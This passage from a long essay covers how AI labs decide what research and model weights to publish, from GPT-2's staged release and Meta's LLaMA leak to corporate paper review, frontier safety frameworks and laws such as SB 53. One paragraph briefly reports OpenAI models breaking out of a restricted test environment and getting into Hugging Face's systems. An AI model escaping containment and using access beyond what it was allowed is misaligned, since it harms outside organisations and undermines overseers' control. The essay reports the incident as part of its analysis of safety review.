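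The critics also disputed whether secrecy would make anyone safer. Zhang argued that a technology for deceiving people loses much of its power once everyone knows about it, as happened with Photoshop. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, The Gradient, argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. OpenAI had borrowed the term "responsible disclosure" from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw reports it to the software's maker and waits for a fix before telling the public. EFF objected that nobody could issue a fix for believable fake news.

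Howard estimated that training a similar model would cost up to about $100,000. A foreign government could easily afford that, while many of the people who might build defences could not. But the delay would give everyone a couple of months to prepare. Howard did not take a side.

Zhang had suggested that OpenAI commit to a release date, and EFF had asked it to give academics the full model. OpenAI partly followed both proposals by planning later release stages and giving its university partners private access. But OpenAI chose the partners, and each had to negotiate a contract.

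### The students who copied it

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, used computing time donated by Google to train a model the same size as GPT-2. On 6 June he explained why he planned to release it and invited people to persuade him otherwise. A week later, after talking to researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere, he announced that he would keep it private.

Leahy still stood by most of his earlier arguments about GPT-2. He changed his mind because he thought somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and researchers needed to make a habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before then. He observed that a career can depend on being first to publish a result, and he wanted researchers to be able to delay a release without ridicule.

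Leahy gave up less by withholding his copy of GPT-2 than it first seemed, because the copy was poor. In *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* (2019), he compared the two models by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. On one standard test, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and the copy scored 109.47. Leahy doubted that the copy was as dangerous as the small model OpenAI had already released. He withheld it partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model, and partly because releasing it would have undermined his message.

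Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, published a much better copy in August. *OpenGPT-2* reports that neither had worked on language models before. They adapted the public code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and rebuilt OpenAI's dataset from Reddit links. Training would have cost about $50,000 at commercial prices, but Google donated the computing time. They could not find out exactly how OpenAI had filtered its data, and their attempts to contact its researchers failed. Their model still performed about as well as GPT-2 on most of the tests they ran.

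The two beginners who copied GPT-2 gave two reasons for releasing the weights. They argued that if they could copy it, many malicious people could too, so secrecy offered little protection. They also argued that large language models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text, and that defenders needed access to one.

OpenAI's refusal to release the model made this copy worth publishing. If the original weights had been public, few people would have wanted a second version that performed about the same. Instead, the students could offer something other researchers lacked, and their success was evidence in a dispute the field was following. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) reports that their dataset, OpenWebText, was still getting close to 500,000 downloads a month. By then both students had moved on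 to doctoral programmes, though they might well have done so without this project.

A company that publishes a paper but withholds the model also makes copying easier. Other researchers learn from the paper what is possible and roughly how to do it, and they have a reason to try because they cannot get the weights. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, based the training settings of a 20-billion-parameter model on those in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper because it could not afford to search for good settings itself.

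But most of the groups that replicated GPT-2 did not publish the result. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five of them, and none had released a full-sized version. Some seem to have shared OpenAI's concerns. Hugging Face decided not to release a large model, and the team behind Grover at first gave its biggest version only to researchers who asked. Others may have kept their copies for commercial use. OpenAI found it hard to learn what other labs were doing, since they usually keep results private until they publish a paper. Solaiman and colleagues saw this as an obstacle to coordination, because the effect of holding back a model depends on whether someone else is about to release one.

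### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

The GPT-2 dispute prompted researchers to look for general rules. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) proposed a way to judge whether publishing research would increase or reduce misuse. Publication helps attackers only if they would not have found the knowledge anyway and are able to use it. It helps defenders if they learn something new from it, if a good defence exists, and if they can deploy that defence widely at a reasonable cost.

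These conditions often favour publishing a software flaw, because programmers can usually write a fix within weeks and send it to every user. AI misuse is often harder to fix because it exploits ordinary social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. No software update can change the fact that people recognise each other by voice. Detection tools can even help people who misuse AI. When Grover's developers used a detector to filter out the fake articles it could recognise, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

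Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases. They considered only security, not the scientific and economic benefits of openness, so their result is not a case for secrecy overall. They also had no measurements of actual misuse. But they explain why it matters which artifacts a lab shares. A new scientific idea is most useful to highly skilled groups that could not quite have found it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, and weights help those who cannot afford the training. Withholding GPT-2's weights could therefore stop a poorly funded spammer but not a government. Solaiman and colleagues likewise expected staged release to affect mainly attackers with low or moderate resources.

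Researchers often defend publication by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because everyone in a field can use it at once. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Gokaslan and Cohen had argued partly that others could do the same work. That argument would not count under this rule, but their point about helping defenders would. A researcher who might lose credit by waiting also has a motive to believe that a rival is about to publish.

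The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large technology companies, began working on publication norms with OpenAI in 2019 and issued recommendations in 2021. It asked researchers to discuss the possible harms of their work in their papers, and research managers to consider those harms early in a project. It also asked conferences to include questions about harms in peer review and to set up a separate process for risky papers.

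One recommendation addressed incentives directly by asking managers to commend researchers who identified possible harms. This would give caution some recognition, which makes sense because someone who decides not to release a model usually has no paper or download count to show for it. But praise from a manager does little for a researcher's reputation elsewhere, and the Partnership could not enforce its advice. In 2023 Solaiman noted that the field still had no body that set standards for releases.

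### Research access at Meta

Solaiman proposed a scale with six levels of access, from most closed to most open: a fully closed system, staged release, a hosted model, an API, downloadable weights, and a fully open system with its data and code. A company can also restrict several of these to approved users. The scale makes the options between secrecy and full release easier to see, but it does not establish which level is safe enough for a given model.

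In 2022 and 2023, Meta tried three kinds of release for research. In May 2022 it released OPT-175B to give researchers an alternative to GPT-3, a model of the same size that OpenAI had offered only through an API. Tech Policy Press quotes Meta's explanation that many more people needed access "in order to conduct reproducible research". Meta published the training code and a log of the problems its engineers had met. Anyone could download the smaller versions, but only approved researchers could get the full model, under a licence that forbade commercial use.

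The restriction seems to have held, but approved researchers also needed enough hardware to run the model. Its 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. The largest AI processors commonly available then had 80 gigabytes of memory, so a university needed at least five just to load the model. In its own tests, Meta found that the model produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 did. This gave researchers who wanted to study such faults a reason to get the weights, which would let them examine the model's inner workings as well as its answers.

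In November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers and reference works. Meta said it would help scientists cope with the volume of new research by summarising papers and writing encyclopedia-style articles. The company published a paper, put the weights online for non-commercial use and opened a public demo. Users found that Galactica wrote confident nonsense in the style of a scientific article, sometimes with invented references, and Meta took the demo down after three days.

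The weights stayed online, so people with the skill and hardware could still run Galactica. Meta had withdrawn the public demo, which had attracted the bad publicity and was the only version it could fully withdraw. Leaving the weights available made little sense if misuse was the main concern. ChatGPT came out two weeks later and also invented references, but OpenAI did not present it as an authority on science, and it stayed online.

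In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta argued that researchers without large computing budgets needed smaller models to study problems such as bias and false statements. It published a paper and the inference code, and gave the weights to academics, government bodies, civil society groups and industrial labs that it approved case by case. The licence allowed only non-commercial research.

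About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the weights. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not stop them from spreading. Meta should have expected the leak, because Solaiman had just warned that approved users could pass weights on. Solaiman had also described how, in 2022, the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer began offering hosted access. LLaMA was also much easier to use than OPT-175B. Its smallest model took up 14 gigabytes, or about 4 after compression, and programmers soon had it running on laptops.

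After the leak, the licence could still deter companies, which risked a lawsuit if they built products on the leaked weights, but not people who already intended to break the law. In June 2023 two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risks. The release also helped researchers, as Meta had promised. In March 2023 a Stanford team spent less than $600 training the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions. Meta dropped the research-only condition for its next version, Llama 2, and let most businesses use it.

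All three releases had a published paper, so Meta's researchers could get credit whether or not the access arrangements worked. The scientific case for sharing weights was strongest for OPT-175B and LLaMA, because outsiders could not do the same studies through an API. But approving applicants by affiliation mainly checks whether they are researchers, and does little to protect a file that thousands of people can copy.

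### Restricted access in 2026

Google limited access to a new model on 30 September 2026. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company would, for now, make Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, available only to selected users. This is also a staged release, but the stages are groups of users rather than model sizes.

Google has more control over access to its Gemini models than Meta had over LLaMA, because the models stay on Google's servers and approved users have no file to pass on. Google can also narrow access again if something goes wrong, whereas OpenAI could not reverse any stage of GPT-2's release.

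In 2019, researchers expected a lab that published a language model paper to release the weights, and OpenAI had to explain why it was not doing so. By 2026, the leading American companies had kept the weights of their best models private for years, and few people expected anything else. Google was deciding who could use the model at all. Companies make such decisions through internal reviews, based on safety tests and business plans. Conference rules on sharing hardly affect these decisions, since even NeurIPS accepts restricted access to a hosted model.

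Google's researchers also have less reason to push for a release. They can publish a complete result, such as DeepMind's proof of a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, without sharing the model that produced it, whereas critics in 2019 could say that OpenAI had published half a result.

Students can no longer undo such a decision, either. Gokaslan and Cohen needed computing time worth $50,000, but only a large company or a government could afford to match Argon from scratch, and a company that succeeded might prefer to sell access. This protection is temporary, however, because training costs fall. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of training a model of GPT-2's class at about $20, or 1/2,500 of the students' estimate. Willison also quotes an essay about the decision to withhold GPT-2 in which Clark, by then at Anthropic, wrote that people can be right about a future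 risk but wrong about its timing.

Publication norms now matter most in deciding which outsiders get early access to a model and what they may say about it. A lab can learn about a model's faults from selected users, as OpenAI did from its partners, but a tester who publishes unflattering results may fear losing access to the next model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose the early users during a staged release. Testers would then not depend on the company's goodwill, and the board could choose people the company might overlook, who would help uncover a wider range of uses. The board would need the company's cooperation, but a company worried about leaks or competitors has reasons to choose the testers itself.

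## Who approves a paper and who approves a model

Different people usually review a company's papers and its models. Paper reviewers mostly worry about competitors, patents and bad publicity, while model reviewers worry about what users might do with the model. Weights can therefore reach the public without safety tests if researchers treat them as just another research output. In other cases, a company publishes a paper but refuses to let its authors release the model.

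Companies have described in some detail how they review models before release, and laws in California and the European Union now require the largest developers to explain how they manage risk. Outsiders know about the review of papers mainly from leaked emails and public disputes.

### What paper reviewers look for

Reviewers check first that a paper doesn't give away trade secrets. In 2020, eight current and former Google employees told the Reuters journalists Dave and Dastin that this was part of the company's standard review. The check has to happen before the preprint is posted, because a secret loses its value once competitors can read it.

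Labs also have to file patent applications before they publish, because in Europe inventors generally can't patent something that is already public, even if they made it public themselves. US law gives them a year after publication to file. Google filed a provisional patent application on the transformer on 23 May 2017, and the researchers posted *Attention Is All You Need* on 12 June. A patent check may therefore delay a paper by only a few weeks, but protecting a trade secret can be a reason never to publish.

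Reviewers may also consider a paper's accuracy and its effect on the company's reputation. These are hard to separate, because a reviewer who dislikes a paper's conclusion can usually find something missing from it. Reviewers can reject the paper, ask for changes or ask the authors to remove the company's name. Google DeepMind has put an embargo on some papers, and Meta has added another review for papers from FAIR.

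### Google's "sensitive topics" and the Gebru dispute

Google added a review of "sensitive topics" in June 2020, according to three employees. Researchers were asked to consult the company's legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on any of dozens of subjects, including China, the oil industry, religion, face analysis and bias in Google's own services. Google said on an internal page that seemingly inoffensive projects were increasingly raising ethical, legal and reputational problems.

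Dave and Dastin found at least three cases in which Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. A senior manager told researchers writing a paper on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide from the real challenges. The draft had mentioned YouTube, which Google owns, and raised concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. The published paper mentioned no Google products and described how such systems can promote accurate information and fairness. It also did not credit the Google researchers, for reasons the journalists could not determine. If Google asked for their names to be left off, the researchers lost the career benefit of publishing even though the findings came out.

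Another paper showed that language models can repeat personal data and copyrighted text from their training data, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. The researchers and company reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about the paper. Google published it after the authors removed a passage on how such leaks could infringe copyright or break European privacy law.

In these cases, Google changed the papers but still allowed their publication. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said its staff had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. But the review began before the research did, so it may also have stopped projects before there was a draft to leak. Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's AI ethics team with Timnit Gebru, said that blocking suitable research on grounds unrelated to good peer review would be censorship.

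Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper she had written with Mitchell, Emily Bender and others. The paper discussed the risks of large language models, including the cost of training them and the biases they learn from text on the web. Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google staff. She objected and set conditions for staying, including that Google name the paper's reviewers. Google said that this was an offer to resign and that it had accepted. Gebru says Google fired her.

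In an email to staff, Dean said the authors had shared the paper only a day before the conference deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. Someone approved it anyway, and the authors submitted it. Reviewers from several departments then decided that the paper left out relevant research, such as work on making models more efficient and less biased.

Google had a fair complaint if it normally enforced the two-week rule. However, Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote on Twitter that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The missing research seems a weak reason to withdraw a paper, since the authors could have added it before the final version was due, and the conference had its own reviewers to judge whether the omission mattered. The demand is easier to explain if Google was worried about criticism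 of a technology it was building into its search engine, but that is an inference. Dave and Dastin could not establish whether the paper had gone through the sensitive topics review.

The conference published the paper in March 2021, listing Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The dispute brought the paper far more readers, so the review failed if Google meant it to protect the company's reputation.

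### How companies review models

The most detailed public account of a release review is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company revised in April 2025. OpenAI reviews each of its most advanced models, called frontier models, before offering it to outsiders. It also reviews powerful agents that only its staff will use. If OpenAI wants to release the weights of a model it already offers through an API, it has to review the model again, because outsiders could retrain it to remove its safeguards once the weights are public.

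OpenAI staff first run automated tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, which can ask for slower and more expensive tests by human experts. If the committee concludes that a model has reached the danger level called High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the next level, Critical, OpenAI needs safeguards while it is still developing the model.

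The committee then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or adding new ones. It is supposed to disrupt the company's plans as little as possible. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, so the committee can slow a release but can't veto it.

OpenAI may also relax its own rules if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards. It must first confirm that the release happened, judge that relaxing its rules would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more cautious than the competitor. Shevlane and Dafoe had warned that everyone in a field can use the excuse that others will publish anyway. OpenAI's conditions make that excuse harder to use, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

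Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic have published similar policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, which tests AI models, notes that companies plan when to run tests and when to halt development, but that their approaches differ. The table shows the companies' positions in their 2025 documents.

| Company | Who makes the final decision | When the company would hold a model back |
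|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council | The model has reached a dangerous level of ability, and the reviewers don't accept the argument that it is safe to release |
| Microsoft | Executives in charge of AI governance, or people they appoint | The risk is still too high after Microsoft has added safeguards |
| Meta | A leadership team | The risk is high; if it is critical, Meta stops development too |
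| OpenAI | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The safeguards don't match the model's level of danger |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | The safeguards don't meet the standard for the model's abilities |

At all five companies, people inside the company make the final decision, and they also have to consider competitors and revenue. These policies focus on the most advanced models, so a small model from a research team may go through a different review or none. The policies can also become outdated. In August 2026, OpenAI described its original framework, written largely in 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

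OpenAI's examples of what triggers a release review do not include papers. If a paper explained how to train a model with a dangerous ability, the Safety Advisory Group might never read it, and the people checking it for trade secrets would have to notice the danger themselves.

### WizardLM-2: a model that skipped its tests

Microsoft had a stricter rule in 2024 that required a safety review for every model its staff wanted to publish. Its Deployment Safety Board tested whether a model would do harmful things such as produce violent or disturbing content, according to a report by The Information quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024).

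In April 2024, a team at Microsoft Research Asia put the weights of a language model called WizardLM-2 online, with a blog post describing its abilities. Microsoft deleted the model within hours. The team apologised on X, explaining that it had not released a model for months and did not know the new process. Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024) reports that the team had "accidentally missed" a test for toxic output.

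By then, several people had downloaded the model and reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face. Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media, whose article *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could remove the model from the internet. The team promised to finish the missing test quickly, but Microsoft does not appear to have released the model again.

The team was used to publishing, and ICLR had accepted two papers on its earlier models that year. Putting weights on Hugging Face takes an account and a few commands, and the site does not require approval from a company's safety board. Microsoft's rule therefore worked only if the researchers remembered it. Microsoft could have prevented the accident by letting only release staff publish from its official accounts, though a researcher could still have deliberately used a personal one.

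The release probably did little harm. The team had built the largest version on Mixtral 8x22B, which the French company Mistral had put online days earlier, so anyone who wanted a powerful model without Microsoft's safeguards could already download one. There is no evidence that the researchers skipped the test to get credit sooner. But a team could make the same mistake with a more dangerous model, and Microsoft could not take that one back either.

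### VibeVoice: a release that Microsoft regretted

Microsoft also withdrew code from VibeVoice, a text-to-speech system, but for a different reason. It released the system, which could produce up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers, on 25 August 2025. On 5 September, Microsoft removed the code because it had found people using it "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the project's GitHub page, gives no details of those uses but warns that people could use realistic speech for impersonation and fraud.

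Microsoft has not suggested that the VibeVoice team skipped a review, so this was probably not a repeat of WizardLM-2. Reviewers can measure how realistic a voice sounds much more easily than they can predict what thousands of strangers will do with it. But the risk of impersonation was foreseeable, and Microsoft could have restricted access from the start if it found that risk unacceptable.

The withdrawal was also incomplete. Volunteers had already saved the code, and in 2026 Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face still listed the weights of a smaller version. Removing the code therefore mostly inconvenienced people who couldn't find a copy.

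The researchers lost little academic credit. ICLR accepted their paper for an oral presentation in 2026, an honour it gives to few papers, and Microsoft announced the acceptance next to the notice about the removed code. A team can get full credit for work whose release its own company regretted, so researchers have little professional reason to worry about misuse unless their managers or reviewers make them.

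### Meena and LaMDA: researchers who wanted a release

In January 2020, Google researchers published a paper on Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters that could chat about almost anything. Google allowed the paper to be published but said it would not offer a public demo, because it still had to address safety and bias. It also considered releasing the model's weights but never did.

Daniel De Freitas, who had started the project, kept working on the chatbot with Noam Shazeer, one of the researchers behind the transformer, and it became LaMDA. According to a 2023 report in *The Wall Street Journal*, the two wanted to give the public access to it and add it to Google's voice assistant. Executives refused several times, and at least once said it did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its own chatbots to the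 public the next year.

Google published a paper on LaMDA in January 2022, so its authors still received credit. That was evidently not enough for De Freitas and Shazeer, who wanted people to use what they had built. The biologists Stern studied accepted less pay for the right to publish, but some AI researchers seem to care at least as much about the right to release their work.

Google's caution set it back. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google hurried to open its own chatbot, Bard, which ran on a version of LaMDA, in March 2023. In 2024 it rehired Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had left to found Character.AI, in a deal that reportedly cost $2.7 billion and included a licence to the company's technology. The reviewers still had grounds for concern, since LaMDA could produce false and offensive answers, as its own developers acknowledged. But Google was much more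 willing to accept those faults once a competitor had a popular product, which suggests that the review was never only about safety.

### OpenAI's three stages

A model can do damage before anyone tries to release it. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their restricted environment during an internal cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release, so a review held just before release would not have caught it.

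OpenAI described its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. It now divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff and use by outsiders. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Reviewers assess both the model and its safeguards, according to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

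During research, the model has no live internet access, and OpenAI monitors everything it produces. The company relies mainly on isolating the model because it does not yet trust training alone to make a model behave safely.

Before OpenAI staff can use the model in their normal work, the company has to test how it behaves and how easily people can monitor it. One test replays records from Codex, the company's coding assistant, to see what the model would do. After testing, staff can connect the model to the internet and to the company's chat system and source code. OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk because a badly behaved model could then damage the systems the company uses to build other models.

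Before outsiders get access, OpenAI runs more safety tests and reviews any warnings that came up while staff used the model. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers. The Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at any stage. A board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, oversees the process.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for starting even earlier, by requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error).

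These rules cover only the model, and its results go through publication review. OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids, and cites this as an example of the unusually large experiments it runs during research. A model can therefore produce a major paper without passing the review for staff use. This is usually fine for a proof, but a paper on biology or hacking could contain dangerous information that the model's safety reviews would not catch.

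OpenAI's safety committee, the Safety Advisory Group, has a say over one kind of publication, reports on safety incidents. Any employee can propose publishing one, and the committee decides if staff disagree. That makes it harder for managers to suppress an embarrassing report, although the committee is still part of the company.

### What the law counts as a release

European and American lawmakers also treat research differently from release. The EU's AI Act exempts models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development on any other model until the developer puts it on the EU market or into service, except for tests under real-world conditions.

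Under the EU AI Act, releasing a model for free counts as placing it on the market if the company does so in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission's guidelines from July 2025 list uploading a model to a public repository as an example. A corporate lab can therefore publish a paper without triggering the Act, but it probably loses the research exemption if it also posts the weights. A research-only licence might help it argue that the model serves only science, but that argument would be weak if the company also used the model in its products.

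California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies on the term "deploy", which it defines as making a model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The definition excludes making a model available mainly to develop or evaluate it. Posting weights on Hugging Face therefore counts as deployment, whether or not a paper comes with them. Letting staff use the model or giving it to an outside safety tester does not.

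The definition of deployment is less clear for gated releases. Researchers who get a model's weights to study its biases are evaluating the model. If they use the same weights to analyse medical records, they are using the model, so the company has deployed it. Meta's research licences for OPT-175B and LLaMA would have allowed both.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a frontier model. The report describes the model's intended uses and summarises the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks. The law also covers some activity before deployment, since large developers must assess the risks of using a model internally.

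The law, however, covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, far more than WizardLM-2 or VibeVoice used. For most models that research teams release with their papers, the company's own review is the only one.

Under the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), developers assessing catastrophic risk don't have to count information that people can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. A company would not need a transparency report to publish a paper with dangerous details, and a later model that repeated those details could then be judged safer under the law.

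Companies now use their internal reviews to satisfy these laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI must add safeguards before deploying the model. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees this for the EU. Publication review has no such legal backing, and a company can change it, or stop a paper, without telling anyone.

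### One review or two

A company could close some of the gaps by sending papers and models to the same reviewers. They would see when a paper promised weights or explained something dangerous, and they could consider the paper and the model together.

A large company could manage the extra work. Dean counted more than 1,000 research projects at Google in a year. If safety reviewers spent ten hours on each of 1,000 papers, they would need 10,000 hours, or the time of five or six full-time staff. But authors often finish a paper just before a conference deadline, and even a short queue could make them miss it. Most of the papers held up would pose no danger.

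A more serious objection concerns scientific freedom, because a committee that can stop any paper on vague grounds of harm can also stop one that embarrasses the company. Google's sensitive topics review brought lawyers and public relations staff into decisions about research, and authors could not easily tell whether a requested change was meant to improve accuracy or protect the company's image. A safety committee with the same power might use it more responsibly, but authors would have no way to be sure. If papers and models are reviewed separately, a company can at least publish unwelcome findings about a model it has good reason not to release.

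A company can get most of the benefit of a single review with less work by keeping two reviews and asking authors, when they submit a paper for approval, whether it comes with a model, promises one or describes a dangerous ability. Only papers with a "yes" would go to the safety reviewers. If that were one paper in twenty, the work in the Google example would fall from 10,000 hours to 500. The company should also control who can upload weights from its accounts, because the WizardLM-2 team might also have forgotten to fill in the form.

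This would not have helped Gebru, whose dispute was about a paper with no model attached. Authors in that position need reviewers who identify themselves and give their reasons in writing, and someone outside the reviewers' departments who can overrule them. Google's managers had little reason to offer that in 2020, because they would have given up control over what the company's researchers said about its products.

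## When labs restrict publication to protect a competitive lead

Google, OpenAI and Meta all tightened control over what their researchers could publish between 2023 and 2025, apparently in large part because competitors were learning from the published work. The biologists in Stern's study gave up about a quarter of their pay to work where they could publish, so a lab that restricts publishing might have to pay more or lose people. Google DeepMind did lose people, but many of them went to companies that publish far fewer papers than Google.

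### GPT-4 and Google's change of policy

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a long report, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The report gives the model's scores on dozens of exams, including a mock bar exam on which it placed in the top 10%, and describes risks such as disinformation, but leaves out the model's size, hardware, dataset and training method. OpenAI gave two reasons for the omissions, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

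Even for its main technical result, the report disclosed only some of the data. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from much smaller training runs, some of which used about a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The report's graph shows that the prediction worked, but it gives computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can't tell how much any of the runs used.

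Outsiders had to guess GPT-4's size. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) estimated it at about 17 trillion parameters if the model followed the published rules for how models improve with size, or about 1.1 trillion if it used only part of its network for each word. Because these estimates differed by a factor of about 15, outsiders could not tell how much of GPT-4's improvement came from size and how much from better methods.

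Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that week that safety was a weaker reason than competition for restricting publication, though he expected this to change.

Google changed its publication policy in February 2023. Jeff Dean, who had run Google's AI research like a university department, told his staff to hold off on sharing their work with outsiders, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. They had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. Dean said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers, and he wanted new papers to wait until Google had turned the work into products. His claim had some basis, since the T in ChatGPT stands for transformer, Google's design from 2017.

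### DeepMind's embargo

On 1 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on some "strategic" papers about generative AI. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, and said the company blocked some papers altogether. One current researcher, quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, could not imagine DeepMind publishing the transformer paper now.

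Conference deadlines can easily make a six-month delay longer. A DeepMind researcher who finished a paper in time for ICLR's mid-September deadline couldn't submit it anywhere until mid-March. The next of the three big conferences to take papers would be NeurIPS, in May, so the paper would reach reviewers eight months late. If another team posted the same idea as a preprint in the meantime, the DeepMind researcher would lose the credit for being first.

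ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that an anonymous researcher told the *Financial Times* that being unable to publish is "a career killer", and that the publication rules were a direct reason for some people to leave. The complaint is probably too strong for established staff at DeepMind, because rival labs hire them readily and former colleagues at those labs can vouch for their unpublished work. It applies better to junior researchers who are unknown outside the lab, or to those who hope to move to a university.

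DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to research. In 2026 it published the AlphaGenome paper and the proofs on the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, neither of which would help a competitor train a better chatbot. But Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* quotes Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive at the time, as saying in January 2026 that commercial pressure meant companies could not share some research as openly as before. He called this a shame but understandable.

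Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. DeepMind had published AlphaFold 3 without code a year earlier, which suggests it was already holding back valuable scientific work before anyone reported an embargo.

### Meta's extra review and Yann LeCun

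In autumn 2025, Meta began requiring an additional review of papers from its FAIR lab before publication, two people told The Information. Six people said some members of the lab saw this as a new limit on their freedom. Meta had spent much of the year reorganising its AI work, and wanted FAIR to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors.

Meta denied suppressing research. A spokesperson quoted in heise online's *FAIR* called research one of the main pillars of Meta Superintelligence Labs and said "we have not prevented researchers from publishing". The denial and the complaints can both be true, because a review that approves every paper still takes up researchers' time, and they may avoid subjects that they expect to cause trouble. Outsiders would learn more from figures on how many papers Meta had delayed, or how many its researchers had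 dropped, than from the denial.

The new review bothered LeCun so much that he talked to colleagues in September about quitting as FAIR's chief scientist. He left Meta within months and started AMI Labs, which launched in January 2026. But The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* reports that he considered quitting partly because Meta had chosen Shengjia Zhao as chief scientist of its superintelligence labs.

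LeCun also thinks that large language models, on which Meta was spending heavily, are a dead end. At a conference in July, he explained that he had left to build world models, systems that learn to predict how the physical world behaves (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He might have left even if FAIR's rules had never changed.

LeCun's case for openness is more useful evidence about publication rules than his departure. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview by a senior Google executive, he accepts that companies have to keep some work secret. He argues that basic research benefits most from publication, while work close to a product depends on details of the company's own systems that would not make a good paper anyway. He also argues that a company that forbids its scientists to discuss their research will have a hard time hiring good ones.

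LeCun also thinks secrecy makes the research worse. He had seen ideas move up through management at industrial labs and look amazing because nobody had challenged them. Publishing puts work in front of outside reviewers, and citations or a conference prize can alert managers to work they have overlooked. It also keeps researchers motivated when a product might be twenty years away.

He even suggests that any problem a lab can solve in secret was probably not very hard. Recent results are hard to reconcile with that claim. OpenAI built GPT-4 with methods it did not disclose, and in 2026 unreleased models at several companies solved famous mathematical problems. But these labs started from published ideas, including the transformer. If everyone had kept such ideas secret in 2017, all of the labs would probably have progressed more slowly. A company that withholds the next such idea may not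 notice the resulting slowdown for years.

### OpenAI's economists

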